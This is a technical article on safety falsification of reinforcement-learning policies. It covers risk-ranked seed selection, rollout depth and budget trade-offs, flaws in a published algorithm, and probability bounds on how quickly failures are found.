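# Falsifying reinforcement-learning policies by simulating from high-risk starting states under a fixed budget

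## The testing problem and its basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. In most current systems, this rule is a neural network. Researchers use such policies to control walking robots, cars and drones and, in simulation, to set insulin doses. A policy that earns a high average reward can still steer a car into a wall from some states. Falsification means trying to refute the claim that a policy is safe by finding one run in which it breaks a safety rule.

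One family of methods ranks candidate starting states by estimated risk, simulates the policy from the riskiest ones for a limited number of steps, and stops when the policy violates a safety rule. The value of this approach depends on whether it finds violations sooner than simulating from random states does, and on what a tester can conclude if it finds none.

### A robot that must not fall

The running example is *Humanoid*, a standard training environment from the Farama Foundation. It simulates a two-legged robot that must walk forward as fast as possible without falling. At each step, which lasts 0.015 seconds of simulated time, the policy receives 348 numbers describing the body's positions, velocities and forces, and outputs 17 joint torques. The episode ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

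The usual mathematical description of such a setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the current state, and the world moves to a next state and produces a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the process as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

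Safety testing also needs a distribution over starting states and a measure of harm. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a constrained Markov decision process, (S, A, µ, P, R, γ, C, T), where µ is the starting distribution, T is the length of an episode, and C is a list of cost functions, each assigning a non-negative number to every state-action pair.

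Keeping cost separate from reward matters because a policy that falls can earn more reward than one that never does. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays up, plus 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed. Ignoring small penalties for effort and hard contact, a policy that runs at 4 metres per second earns 10 points a step, and one that walks at 1 metre per second earns 6.25. A runner that falls after 700 steps therefore earns 7,000 points, while a walker that stays up for all 1,000 steps earns 6,250.

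A rollout is one simulated run of the policy from a given starting state, recorded as a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A violation is an event in a rollout that breaks the stated safety rule. For the humanoid, the natural rule is that the torso's height must stay within its permitted range. This is only a proxy for "must not fall", since a robot that stumbles badly but keeps its torso at 1.05 passes, and one that leaps above 2.0 fails.

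*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties, which state that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which state that a good event eventually happens. One recorded run can refute a safety property, but no finite run can refute a liveness property, because the good event could still happen after the run ends.

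In practice, step limits make this distinction less clear. Kang and colleagues count a crash in BipedalWalker, another two-legged robot, when the robot falls within 300 steps. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, they count a crash when the car has not reached the top within 200 steps, so a longer limit might turn some crashes into successes. In the driving simulator CARLA, collisions and late arrivals both count as crashes. Crash totals from different benchmarks therefore do not measure the same thing.

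### Seeds, depth and budget

A seed state is a state from which the tester chooses to start a rollout. It is unrelated to the seed of a random-number generator. Testers get seed states in two main ways, and the choice affects what a violation means.

The tester can vary the starting configuration, the settings that define a whole episode. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) define test cases this way and change nothing after the policy's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. Configurations vary in size. Kang and colleagues describe a MountainCar configuration with 2 numbers and a CARLA configuration with 66, which cover the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

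Alternatively, the tester can start from a state recorded in the middle of an earlier episode, such as the humanoid in mid-stride with one foot off the ground. Le and colleagues rank the states in a recorded dataset by estimated risk and keep the N highest as starting states. Starting from a high-risk state saves simulation, but the policy might never reach that state on its own, especially if a different policy produced the recording.

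Some seeds lead to failure under any policy. A humanoid that starts out tilted at 60 degrees will probably fall whatever policy controls it, so the fall is not evidence against the policy being tested. Kang and colleagues therefore count a failure only when a second, independently trained policy completes the task from the same start. They acknowledge that this check is conservative, because it also discards real failures that both policies share.

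The depth limit, L, is the maximum number of steps in one rollout, and the rollout budget is the total simulation allowed, counted in rollouts, steps or hours. With N seeds and one rollout each, a search uses at most N × L steps. A budget of a million steps allows 1,000 full-length humanoid rollouts or 10,000 rollouts of 100 steps (1.5 seconds) each. With the shorter rollouts, the search covers ten times as many seeds but misses every fall that takes longer than 1.5 seconds to develop.

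The unit of the budget also matters, because a rollout that ends in an early fall uses fewer steps than one that survives. Two methods with equal numbers of rollouts may therefore have used quite different amounts of simulation. Computing the risk scores also takes time, though in the simulators used in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), it took little time compared with running the environment.

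### Why the tester needs a simulator

To start a simulation from a chosen seed, a tester must be able to put the system into that state. This is easy for the humanoid, which runs in the MuJoCo physics engine. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation lists the quantities a user must copy to restore a moment exactly, including positions, velocities, applied controls and some stored values from the numerical solver. Stepping the original and the copy then gives identical results. With a physical robot, someone would have to hold it in mid-stride with every joint at the right angle and moving at the right speed.

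Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used state restoration in *FailPoint-X*, a benchmark for robot manipulation, to restart every policy they compared from the same 384 recorded failures. They checked at each restart that the physical state matched exactly. In their survey of related resources, states cannot be reconstructed from the datasets collected only on physical robots. To restore a failure, they had to rebuild both the physics and the internal state of the gripper's controller, which they recovered from the actions that preceded the failure. "State" here has to mean everything that influences what happens next, including any memory inside the policy itself.

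Not every simulator can start in a chosen state. Corso and colleagues note that some search methods need this ability or the ability to replay a run exactly, while others only need the simulator to reset and step forward. If a tester can't set the state directly, they can replay the recorded actions from the beginning of the episode, but this requires simulating those steps again.

### Falsification, risk estimation and verification

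These three activities concern the same policy and safety rule, and people often confuse them. Suppose first that each starting state x always produces the same rollout, and let c(x) = 1 if that rollout contains a violation and c(x) = 0 otherwise.

| Aim | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Is there a violation? | find one x with c(x) = 1 |
| Risk estimation | How often do violations occur? | p = E[c(X)], with X drawn from µ |
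| Verification | Are there none? | prove c(x) = 0 for every x |

The division is standard. In their textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat falsification and failure probability estimation as separate sampling problems, and formal methods as another topic. Corso and colleagues add the search for the most likely failure, a variant of falsification.

A search's hit rate measures failures only among the states it selects, and the most common confusion is to read it as the policy's overall failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 starting states at random, runs the policy from the 100 riskiest and sees 30 falls. The hit rate is 30 per cent, but if the other 9,900 states are all safe, the failure rate across the whole sample is 0.3 per cent. Uesato and colleagues recover an unbiased estimate of p from a guided search by weighting each failure to correct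 for the oversampling of risky starts. This requires every start that can fail to have some chance of selection, whereas a plain top-100 list gives most starts none.

Falsification can also miss many of the ways a policy fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes falsification's main drawback as a tendency to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored. This is a serious problem if engineers want a list of things to repair, but not if they only want to show that a policy is unsafe.

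It is dangerous to treat a search that finds no counterexample as proof that none exists. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which aims to prove a claim about all executions, from falsification, which guarantees nothing when it finds no counterexample. A model checker, for instance, does verification by examining every path of a finite model and either confirming the rule or returning a path that breaks it.

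Such a proof is only as reliable as its model, and Manganaris and colleagues call it burdensome to assume that a discrete model faithfully represents a robot's environment. Scale is also an obstacle because the number of possible executions grows quickly. In 2020, Corso and colleagues judged that networks with millions of weights were generally too large for formal analysis of the weights.

The distinction between risk estimation and verification is less clear for stochastic systems. Le and colleagues give the example of a rule that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps must be at most 0.01. Proving that a system satisfies this rule is verification, even though the rule is about a probability.

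### Random testing and exhaustive simulation

Random testing is a simple baseline for guided search. It runs the policy from starting states drawn at random, and the probability that such a rollout fails is the base failure rate, p. Random testing often misses rare failures because finding the first one takes an average of 1/p rollouts, or about 110,000 for a simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested.

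Random testing is a strong competitor when failure rates are higher. Kang and colleagues ran each policy from 1,000 random configurations and selected policies with comparatively low failure rates: 1.1 per cent for MountainCar, 1.6 per cent for BipedalWalker and 7.2 per cent for CARLA. At these rates, random testing should find its first failure after about 91, 63 and 14 rollouts respectively, which leaves a guided method little room for improvement on CARLA. They also found that developers of new methods often leave random testing out of their comparisons, which makes a claimed speed-up hard to interpret.

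The base failure rate, p, depends on the policy, the safety rule, the depth limit and the starting distribution. By default, the humanoid starts upright with random offsets of at most 0.01 in its positions and velocities. A tester who widened that range would be measuring a different p for the same network.

Exhaustive simulation runs the policy from every starting state, or from every point of a grid laid over them. The number of grid points multiplies with each added dimension, so large spaces take too much computation. Testing ten values for each of the 47 numbers in the humanoid's starting state would require 10⁴⁷ rollouts. Where the space is small enough, an exhaustive run gives a count of the violations that a search could have found, which no other test provides. That count makes it possible to measure coverage, the share of the starting states or of the different ways of failing that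 the search reached. Testing a grid still doesn't establish with certainty what happens from the states between its points.

### Running the same seed twice

In a deterministic system the seed fixes the whole rollout, so running it again wastes budget. In a stochastic system the walker can fall on one run and stay upright on the next from the same seed, so running a seed repeatedly is the only way to learn how risky it is.

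Uesato and colleagues write the outcome as c(x, Z), where x is the starting condition the tester chooses and Z is all the randomness the tester neither controls nor observes. Each starting condition has its own failure probability, f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1). In a deterministic system, f(x) is always 0 or 1. If f(x) is instead 0.2, five runs will all avoid failure with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third, so a tester who rules out a starting condition after five runs without a failure will often be wrong. Because one run from every starting condition is no longer exhaustive, the tester has to divide the budget between new starting conditions and repeats.

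MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic, but rollouts are stochastic if the policy samples its actions randomly. Fixing the random-number generator's setting makes a run repeatable, and changing it gives a new draw from the same seed state. MuJoCo's documentation warns that if a tester restores a mid-episode state without the solver's stored values, tiny numerical differences can grow exponentially until the restored run diverges from the original.

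Hardware can have a similar effect. According to its *Reproducibility and Determinism* page, the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab gives identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and software version, but results can differ between machines. Its physics engine does not guarantee determinism for cloth or soft bodies. A tester who wants others to be able to check a violation should save the full trajectory along with the seed.

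Four kinds of evidence help show whether ranking by risk works. Mathematical arguments establish what follows if the risk scores are accurate, and how much errors in the scores worsen the results. Developers' trials show what a method can do on problems its inventors chose. Independent comparisons run several methods under the same conditions, so they are a better guide to which one to use. Only large reference runs, which are exhaustive or close to it, make it possible to count what a search missed.

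## The procedure step by step

Le and colleagues published their falsification algorithm in June 2025 as one stage of a larger method. It runs only after a model checker has examined a simplified graph of the policy and reported no violation. The tester needs the trained policy, a simulator, and a dataset of earlier episodes that holds the state, action, next state, reward and safety costs at every step. In the paper's prose, the search has seven steps:

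1. Give every state in the dataset a risk score.
2. Keep the N states with the highest scores as seeds.
3. Start a rollout from a seed, with the policy choosing the actions.
4. At each step, measure how unfamiliar the current state and action are, compared with the dataset.
5. If they are familiar, alter ("mutate") the state to push it towards less familiar territory.
6. Compute the risk of the current state and action, and record a violation if it passes a threshold.
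7. End the rollout at a violation or after L steps, and move on to the next seed.

The ranking focuses the search on states where the recorded data already indicate high risk, while the mutations are meant to find failures that the recording missed. The pseudocode uses L differently, but in both versions a recorded violation is only a high risk score and may not lead to a real failure.

### Scoring the candidates

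The scores come from a risk critic, a learned function that estimates the future safety cost of taking an action in a state:

Qᵣ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵣᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to T.

The rollout starts with s₀ = s and a₀ = a, and the policy picks every later action. The cost c(sₜ, aₜ) might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. T is again the episode length, and E is the average over all randomness. The factor γᵣ, between 0 and 1, discounts later costs the way γ discounts later rewards.

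Nobody can compute this average exactly for a complex simulator, so Le and colleagues train a neural network, Q̂ᵣ, to approximate it. For each recorded transition from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, training reduces the loss

J = ½ ( Q̂ᵣ(sₜ, aₜ) − [ c(sₜ, aₜ) + γᵣ E Q̂ᵣ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ] )²,

where aₜ₊₁ is the action the tested policy would take in sₜ₊₁. The square brackets hold the target, which is the cost now plus the discounted estimate of all cost from the next step on. Information about a fall therefore spreads backwards one step at a time. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state one step before a certain fall gets a score of 0.9, the state before that gets 0.81, and so on.

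The discount factor affects which seeds the tester tries. With γᵣ = 0.9, a certain fall 20 steps from now scores 0.12, while a 20 per cent chance of falling on the next step scores 0.18 and ranks higher. With γᵣ = 0.99, the scores are 0.82 and 0.20, so the order reverses. A high discount factor is better for finding slow failures, but only if L is large enough for the rollout to reach them.

Raising γᵣ also has a drawback. The risk critic comes from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which plotted the critic's scores across several navigation tasks. When γᵣ was too high, high scores spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Such a critic still ranks states, but the top N may be little better than a random choice.

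Thananjeyan and colleagues built their critic to protect a robot while it learns a task, rather than to search for failures. The critic scores each action the robot is about to take, and a separate recovery policy takes over when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm there leads to one unnecessarily cautious action, but in testing it can waste a whole rollout. They also made the critic deliberately pessimistic by training two copies and using the higher score, which is sensible for a safety device but is likely to add false alarms to a search.

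Their formula differs from the one Le and colleagues use in a way that matters for the threshold:

Qᵣ(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γᵣ E Qᵣ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), with cₜ equal to 0 or 1.

The factor (1 − cₜ) stops the sum at the first violation, so the score stays between 0 and 1. With γᵣ = 1, the score is exactly the probability of a future violation. Le and colleagues leave the factor out. Suppose a patient's glucose is outside the safe range for six readings in a row, each with a cost of 1. With γᵣ = 0.9, their formula gives a score of about 4.7, while the original gives 1. A threshold of 0.8 can therefore be read as "a violation is likely" only under the original formula.

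*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe-driving methods, keeps the factor even though it lets episodes continue after a violation, because the factor caps the critic's output and prevents overestimates. The loss that Le and colleagues print also has no term that switches off the estimate of future cost when an episode ends. Their dataset records when episodes end, so an implementation could easily add one.

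Selecting states by a threshold is more sensitive to these errors than ranking them and taking the top N. If every score is twice as high as it should be, the top N states stay the same, but many more states pass the threshold. Errors that differ from state to state can change the ranking.

The critic's training data must include violations. Otherwise every cost is 0, the critic learns to output 0 everywhere, and the ranking is arbitrary. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected violations in their navigation tasks by starting the agent in various places and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The critic must also estimate risk for the policy being tested. Their critic estimates the risk of the task policy and the recovery policy working together, so its scores would probably be too low for the task policy alone wherever the recovery policy used to intervene.

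Some evidence suggests that such critics detect real danger. In most tasks in Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred, so the score had passed the threshold beforehand. This doesn't show how often the score passed the threshold when there was no danger. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues say that existing methods often produce overly cautious policies or diffuse cost estimates, and diffuse estimates are bad for ranking.

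Le and colleagues rank states by "the risk estimate from the model checker", but each node in their model's graph stands for a cluster of similar states and carries one risk estimate. If every state in a cluster inherits that estimate, the states tie, and all N seeds could come from a single cluster. The paper does not explain how to break ties. A tester can avoid the problem by scoring each state directly, using the action the policy would take there, and by limiting the number of seeds from any one cluster.

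### Measuring unfamiliarity

A critic's scores are only as good as the data behind them, so the algorithm also estimates how well the dataset covers each state and action. It uses five encoders, neural networks that turn a state and an action into a vector. Encoder k computes one vector for the state, uₖ(s), and one for the action, wₖ(a), and adds them: fₖ(s, a) = uₖ(s) + wₖ(a). The uncertainty is the largest squared distance between any two encoders' vectors:

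Uncertainty(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖².

The idea is that networks trained on the same data should agree about inputs that resemble the data and disagree about inputs that do not. Le and colleagues took the measure from Dukkipati, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement*. They train each encoder to maximise

log σ(v · v⁺) + log(1 − σ(v · v⁻)) − λ‖v̂ − v⁺‖².

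In this formula, v is the vector for a recorded state, v⁺ is the vector for the state that followed it, and v⁻ is the vector for another state picked from the dataset. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The first two terms make v similar to v⁺ and different from v⁻. The vector v̂ combines the state and the action, and the last term, weighted by λ, moves it closer to the vector for the next state.

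This loss has a weakness when used for an ensemble. It depends only on distances and angles between vectors from the same encoder, so rotating all of one encoder's vectors together doesn't change it. Two encoders can therefore fit the data equally well and still map the same familiar state to vectors that are far apart. Before relying on the measure, a tester should check that it gives lower values for recorded states kept out of training than for states known to be unlike the data. The same check provides a reasonable value for the threshold, δ.

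Dukkipati and colleagues found that their full method, which uses this measure to decide where to collect new training data, needed up to 75 per cent less new interaction than competing methods. This is encouraging, but they aimed to improve a policy, not falsify one. They start from the most uncertain candidates, count the budget in single steps, and can end a trajectory early when it reaches familiar states. Le and colleagues start from the riskiest candidates and change the state when a trajectory reaches familiar ones.

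The reason given for choosing unfamiliar states is that familiar ones are unlikely to reveal a new violation. This makes sense when the tester already knows about the recorded failures and wants to find others. But familiar states can also be unsafe. If the dataset contains many states just before a fall, running the policy from them is the quickest way to show that it falls.

The pseudocode checks uncertainty before the first simulated step and mutates the state if uncertainty is low. The seeds come from the dataset, so most should have low uncertainty, unless the tested policy picks an action there that the recording lacks. A typical seed would therefore mutate before the policy had acted from it, and the risk ranking would select only the neighbourhood where the search begins.

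### Mutating the state

To mutate a state, Le and colleagues move it a small distance in the direction that most increases the error of a value function:

s′ₜ = sₜ + η ∇ₛ | Qtarget(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) |², where Qtarget(sₜ₊₁) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′).

The function Q estimates future reward, r is the reward for the current step, γ is the discount factor, and a′ ranges over the possible next actions. The difference between Qtarget and Q is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much the estimate of future reward changes after one more step. The gradient ∇ₛ gives the direction in which the squared error grows fastest as the state changes, and η is the step size. The paper uses α for both this step size and the risk threshold, although the two are unrelated.

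A one-dimensional example shows how a gradient step on the state increases the squared error. Let Q(s, a) = 2s and s = 1, with the target fixed at 5. The error is 3 and its square is 9. The gradient of the squared error with respect to s is 2 × (5 − 2) × (−2) = −12, so with η = 0.01 the state moves from 1 to 0.88. Q falls to 1.76, the error rises to 3.24, and its square rises to about 10.5.

Le and colleagues argue that a large TD error often marks a state that training explored poorly. This is plausible, but the formula squares the error and has no term for safety, so the search favors a state from which the humanoid unexpectedly runs faster as strongly as one from which it unexpectedly falls. A tester who wants mutations to raise risk could add the gradient of the risk critic, but the search would then depend even more on that critic.

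The formula also requires the reward and next state that follow from sₜ. Once sₜ is mutated, the recorded values no longer apply, and getting new ones takes another simulated step. The pseudocode passes only the current state to its mutation function and does not show where the other values come from. If they come from the simulator, the extra steps should count toward the budget, because a search with 20 mutations per step could use far more simulation than its number of rollouts suggests.

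### A worked example

The basic search is easier to follow without mutations. Suppose the simulator is deterministic, the tester watches directly for violations, and the dataset contains six candidates:

| Candidate | Risk score | Outcome if run | Steps used with L = 4 | Steps used with L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | never violates | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0.85 | violates at step 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0.60 | never violates | not run | 2 |
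| D | 0.35 | violates at step 2 | not run | not run |
| E | 0.20 | never violates | not run | not run |
| F | 0.05 | never violates | not run | not run |

With N = 3, the seeds are A, B and C. When L = 4, A is a false alarm that uses all 4 steps, and B then violates the rule at its third step. The tester has a counterexample after 7 steps and can stop. When L = 2, the three rollouts use 6 steps in total and find nothing, because the rollout from B stops one step before the violation.

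The policy is equally unsafe in both cases. The second search shows only that none of the three seeds leads to a violation within 2 steps. D would have led to one in that time, but its score was too low for it to become a seed. With N = 4 and L = 2, the search would have found D's violation after 8 steps.

The ranking in this example is reasonable but barely helps. If the tester tried the six candidates in random order with L = 4, an average of 1⅓ harmless candidates would come before the first harmful one. Those would take about 5.3 steps and the harmful one 2.5 on average, for a total of about 7.8. The ranked search takes 7 steps, and would take 3 if a harmless candidate were not ranked first.

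### Two stopping rules

When a rollout reaches a violation, the tester can end that rollout and move to the next seed, or end the whole search. In the example with L = 4, ending the search at B uses 7 steps in total, while moving on to C uses 11 and finds no more violations.

A tester who only wants to show that a policy is unsafe should stop at the first confirmed violation, while an engineer looking for faults to repair should continue. When Le and colleagues' pseudocode finds a violation, it ends that rollout and moves on to the next seed until it has tried them all, so it can record at most N violations. Several of these may be the same fault reached from neighbouring seeds.

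Both practices occur in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition whose falsification category covers controllers for vehicles, aircraft and other systems. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), tools typically stop when they find an input that breaks the requirement, and the rules cap each attempt at 1,500 simulations. One entry, ConBO-LS, instead searches for violations of several requirements at once. After violating one, it drops that requirement and uses the rest of the same 1,500 simulations on the others.

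The number of rollouts until the first violation is meaningful under either stopping rule, but total violations cannot be compared between a search that stops at the first violation and one that continues. Reports of a falsification trial should therefore state the stopping rule along with N and L.

### Gaps in the published algorithm

The paper's prose and its pseudocode disagree about the depth limit, and they share a weak definition of a violation.

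L is the maximum depth of a trajectory in the prose, but in the pseudocode it is the maximum number of mutations at each step, and the rollout continues until the episode ends or the critic's score passes the threshold. The experiments fit the pseudocode better, since Le and colleagues test a "mutation depth" of 1, 10 and 20, and a trajectory limit of 1 would reduce every rollout to a single step.

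Whether L limits the length of a rollout or the number of mutations per step makes a large difference to the budget. The insulin-dosing task simulates 24 hours in 10-minute steps, so each episode has 144 steps. If L = 20 limits the rollout length, 100 rollouts take at most 2,000 steps. If it limits mutations per step, the same 100 rollouts can take 14,400 steps and involve up to 288,000 mutations. A tester should set the rollout length and the number of mutations per step separately.

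The main text gives a budget of 100 episodes but no values for the uncertainty threshold, the risk threshold or N. It refers to an appendix for the thresholds. The pseudocode runs one rollout per seed, so N = 100 would fit the budget, but this value is inferred. A tester needs all three values to repeat the search, and the risk threshold matters most because of how the algorithm defines a violation.

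The pseudocode records a violation when the risk critic's score exceeds the threshold. It never checks whether the policy has broken the safety rule. In the worked example, if the threshold is 0.8 and no mutations occur, A and B exceed it immediately, so the algorithm records two violations and ends each rollout after one simulated step. A is a false alarm, while B leads to a real failure that the tester never sees because the rollout ends two steps before it happens.

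Seed selection makes this worse. The algorithm uses the same critic to pick the highest-risk states and then to check whether their risk is high. If the threshold lies below the scores of the top N, every seed counts as a violation unless a mutation lowers its score. An implementation that followed the pseudocode could therefore record a violation in its first rollout even if the policy never failed. Le and colleagues report a violation in the first rollout in all their environments.

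Real failures can also go unrecorded. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and B's score stays below it until the robot falls at step 3. The fall ends the episode and stops the loop, so the algorithm moves to the next seed without adding B to its list. The number of flagged states can therefore be higher or lower than the number of real violations.

Mutation adds to the problem because it moves states towards regions where the critic has little data. *SEVI* (2026) describes a critic that estimates its own uncertainty along with the risk. This uncertainty can be high in poorly explored regions or outside the training data. SEVI's safety mechanism overrides an action when either estimate is too high. That is prudent for a robot in the real world, but high uncertainty isn't evidence that a policy is unsafe, so a tester should record the uncertainty of every flagged state next to its risk score.

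The pseudocode also omits any command that puts the simulator into the seed state or the mutated state. It changes a variable called currentState, gets the policy's action for that state, and then advances the simulator one step. Unless the mutation function resets the simulator in code that the paper does not show, the simulator is still in its previous state and would apply an action chosen for a different one. For example, a humanoid that was walking normally might receive the joint torques for recovering from a stumble, and the tester, not the policy, would have caused any resulting fall.

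To fix this, the tester should set the full simulator state after choosing the seed and again after each mutation, reading the state back each time before querying the policy for an action. Some mutated states will fail at this point. For example, a gradient step can put the humanoid's foot below the floor, and a simulator may then throw the robot into the air.

### Confirming a flagged state

To confirm a flagged state, the tester restores it in the simulator, runs the unmodified policy without further mutations, and checks the safety rule itself at every step. If the policy breaks the rule within the depth limit, the trajectory is a counterexample. If it does not, the flag remains unconfirmed, and several more runs may be worthwhile if the simulator is stochastic.

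This check takes almost no work to set up in two of the three tasks Le and colleagues use, Navigation2 and Maze. The simulators for both, which come from Thananjeyan and colleagues, end the episode when the agent hits an obstacle or wall. The insulin task has no such built-in signal, but a tester can compare each glucose reading with the safe range of 65 to 105 milligrams per decilitre.

ARIsTEO, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, targets models that take hours to simulate, so it first searches for failures on a fast approximation. As Khandait and colleagues explain, it then runs each apparent failure on the original model. If the failure is spurious, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation and searches again. A risk critic is also a fast approximation of the simulator, and its false alarms could be used as training data in the same way.

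It helps if someone other than the tool's developers repeats the check. ARCH-COMP's organisers introduced independent validation of falsifying inputs in 2021, and the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* records that it uncovered several issues. In 2026, Khandait and colleagues checked whether each submitted input stayed within the allowed range and broke the requirement, and whether the reported score agreed with that verdict.

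The validator could not confirm some results from the tool FalCAuN, which checks signals only at separate moments and misses what happens between them. It also rejected some valid inputs because the submitted files were not precise enough. For example, a throttle angle just below the forbidden value of 61.2 degrees became exactly 61.2 when participants exported it. A tester should therefore check the safety rule at the simulator's finest time step and store states at full precision.

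### Checking that a state can be reached

Confirming a violation from a mutated state does not show that the policy could ever reach that state. The mutation formula treats the state as a list of numbers that can change independently, but in most systems they depend on each other. In Navigation2, the agent observes only its two-dimensional position, so the main danger is that a mutation puts it inside an obstacle. In the insulin task, the state includes current and past glucose levels, absorption from the gut and recent meals. A mutation could give a patient a glucose history that no sequence of meals and doses would produce.

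The tester should first reject states that break the simulator's constraints, such as overlapping bodies or joints bent beyond their limits, and then look for a route to the mutated state from an ordinary starting state. The strongest evidence is a rollout in which the tested policy starts normally, reaches the mutated state and then violates the rule. That rollout is a complete counterexample on its own, so the tester no longer needs the mutated state.

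If the policy does not reach the chosen state by itself, another controller might. Dukkipati and colleagues faced a similar problem in environments where a rollout cannot start from an arbitrary state. They trained a separate policy on the recorded data to travel from the normal start to the group of states nearest their target, and began exploring from there. A tester could do the same and hand control to the tested policy once the system arrives. This would show that the system can physically get close to the state, although the tested policy might never go there by itself.

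A failure from a state the policy would never reach on its own may still matter, because outside events can put the system there. A self-driving system can take over from a human driver at an awkward moment, and someone can push a walking robot into a posture it would never adopt. Such a failure is evidence about the policy's robustness to that event, and the tester should name the event. If no plausible event leads to the state, the failure gives no reason to think the policy is unsafe in use.

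Mutating the actions that lead up to a state avoids part of the problem. The tester replays a recorded episode to a point shortly before the seed, adds small disturbances to the next few actions, then lets the policy continue. Every resulting state obeys the simulator's physics, and the tester knows exactly which disturbances led to it. However, the search can no longer jump straight to an unfamiliar region, and the extra steps count towards the budget.

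## What can be proved about choosing seeds and dividing the budget

A tester with a fixed budget must choose which seeds to run and whether to use the steps on more seeds or longer rollouts. We can prove much about both choices with elementary probability, before running any trials. Let f(s) be the probability that a rollout from seed s violates the safety rule within L steps. Raising L cannot lower f(s), because a longer rollout includes every violation in the shorter one.

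### The best seed when the risks are known

Suppose first that the tester knows f exactly. Uesato and colleagues state that repeatedly running the seed with the largest f minimises the expected number of rollouts before a violation. They leave the short proof to the reader.

Write f* for the largest value of f, and K for the number of rollouts up to and including the first violation. However the tester picks the next seed, even if the choice depends on earlier results, each new rollout has a chance of at most f* of ending in a violation. The chance that the first n rollouts are all clean is therefore at least (1 − f*)ⁿ. The expected value of K is the sum of these chances over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

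E[K] = Σₙ P(first n rollouts are clean) ≥ Σₙ (1 − f*)ⁿ = 1/f*.

No strategy does better than repeating the riskiest seed, because doing so turns the inequality into an equality. If that seed leads to a fall on one run in five, the tester needs five rollouts on average to see a fall.

The proof relies on fresh randomness in every rollout, so the advice does not hold in a deterministic system. In such a system, a tester who knew f would already know which seeds fail, and one who had only an estimate of f could repeat a safe seed forever. Lin and colleagues' tests were deterministic because they ran every test with the same random-number setting.

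Relying on estimated risks is also a problem in stochastic systems. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the top seed is a false alarm with f = 0, and that otherwise every rollout from it fails. Repeating the seed until a failure occurs takes one rollout with 90 per cent probability, but the expected number of rollouts is infinite because a false alarm would be repeated forever.

Each clean rollout is evidence that the seed is a false alarm. Suppose each highly ranked seed is equally likely to be a real hazard (f = 0.5) or a false alarm (f = 0). The first rollout then has a 1 in 4 chance of producing a violation. That chance falls to 1 in 6 after one clean rollout and to 1 in 10 after two. If an untested seed with the same initial odds is available, the tester should switch to it after a single clean rollout.

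### Running the best of a random pool

Uesato and colleagues draw n starting conditions at random, estimate the risk of each, and run only the one with the highest estimate. They repeat this with a fresh pool until the policy fails. They don't search all possible starts for the highest estimated risk because that start may be hard to find and its true risk may be low. They used pools of 1,000 for a simulated racing car and 10,000 for a humanoid.

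This method can be at most n times as fast as random testing, where n is the number of starts in the pool. The risk of the chosen start cannot exceed the sum of the risks of all n starts, which averages np, where p is the base failure rate. The expected number of rollouts is therefore at least 1/(np), compared with 1/p for random testing. With p = 1/110,000 and n = 10,000, even perfect scores could not bring the average below 11 rollouts.

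A larger pool raises that limit, but it also makes the search more vulnerable to errors at the top of the ranking. Suppose one safe start in 1,000 wrongly gets a higher score than any dangerous one. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten of these false alarms, so nearly every rollout is wasted. About 37 per cent of pools of 1,000 contain none, compared with about 90 per cent of pools of 100.

The failure predictors that Uesato and colleagues trained seem to have had few such errors. Shrinking the pool to a tenth of its original size multiplied the median amount of simulation needed to find a failure by more than four in both tasks. Making it ten times larger than the original reduced that amount by a factor of 1.7 for the car and 2.4 for the humanoid. With a less reliable failure predictor, larger pools might increase the amount of simulation needed, and a few trial rollouts at different pool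 sizes would show whether they do.

### The chance of a find from N seeds

Now suppose the tester runs N seeds once each, with independent randomness. All of them come back clean with probability (1 − f(s₁)) × (1 − f(s₂)) × … × (1 − f(s_N)), so

P(at least one violation) = 1 − ∏ (1 − f(sᵢ)), and

expected number of violating rollouts = Σ f(sᵢ).

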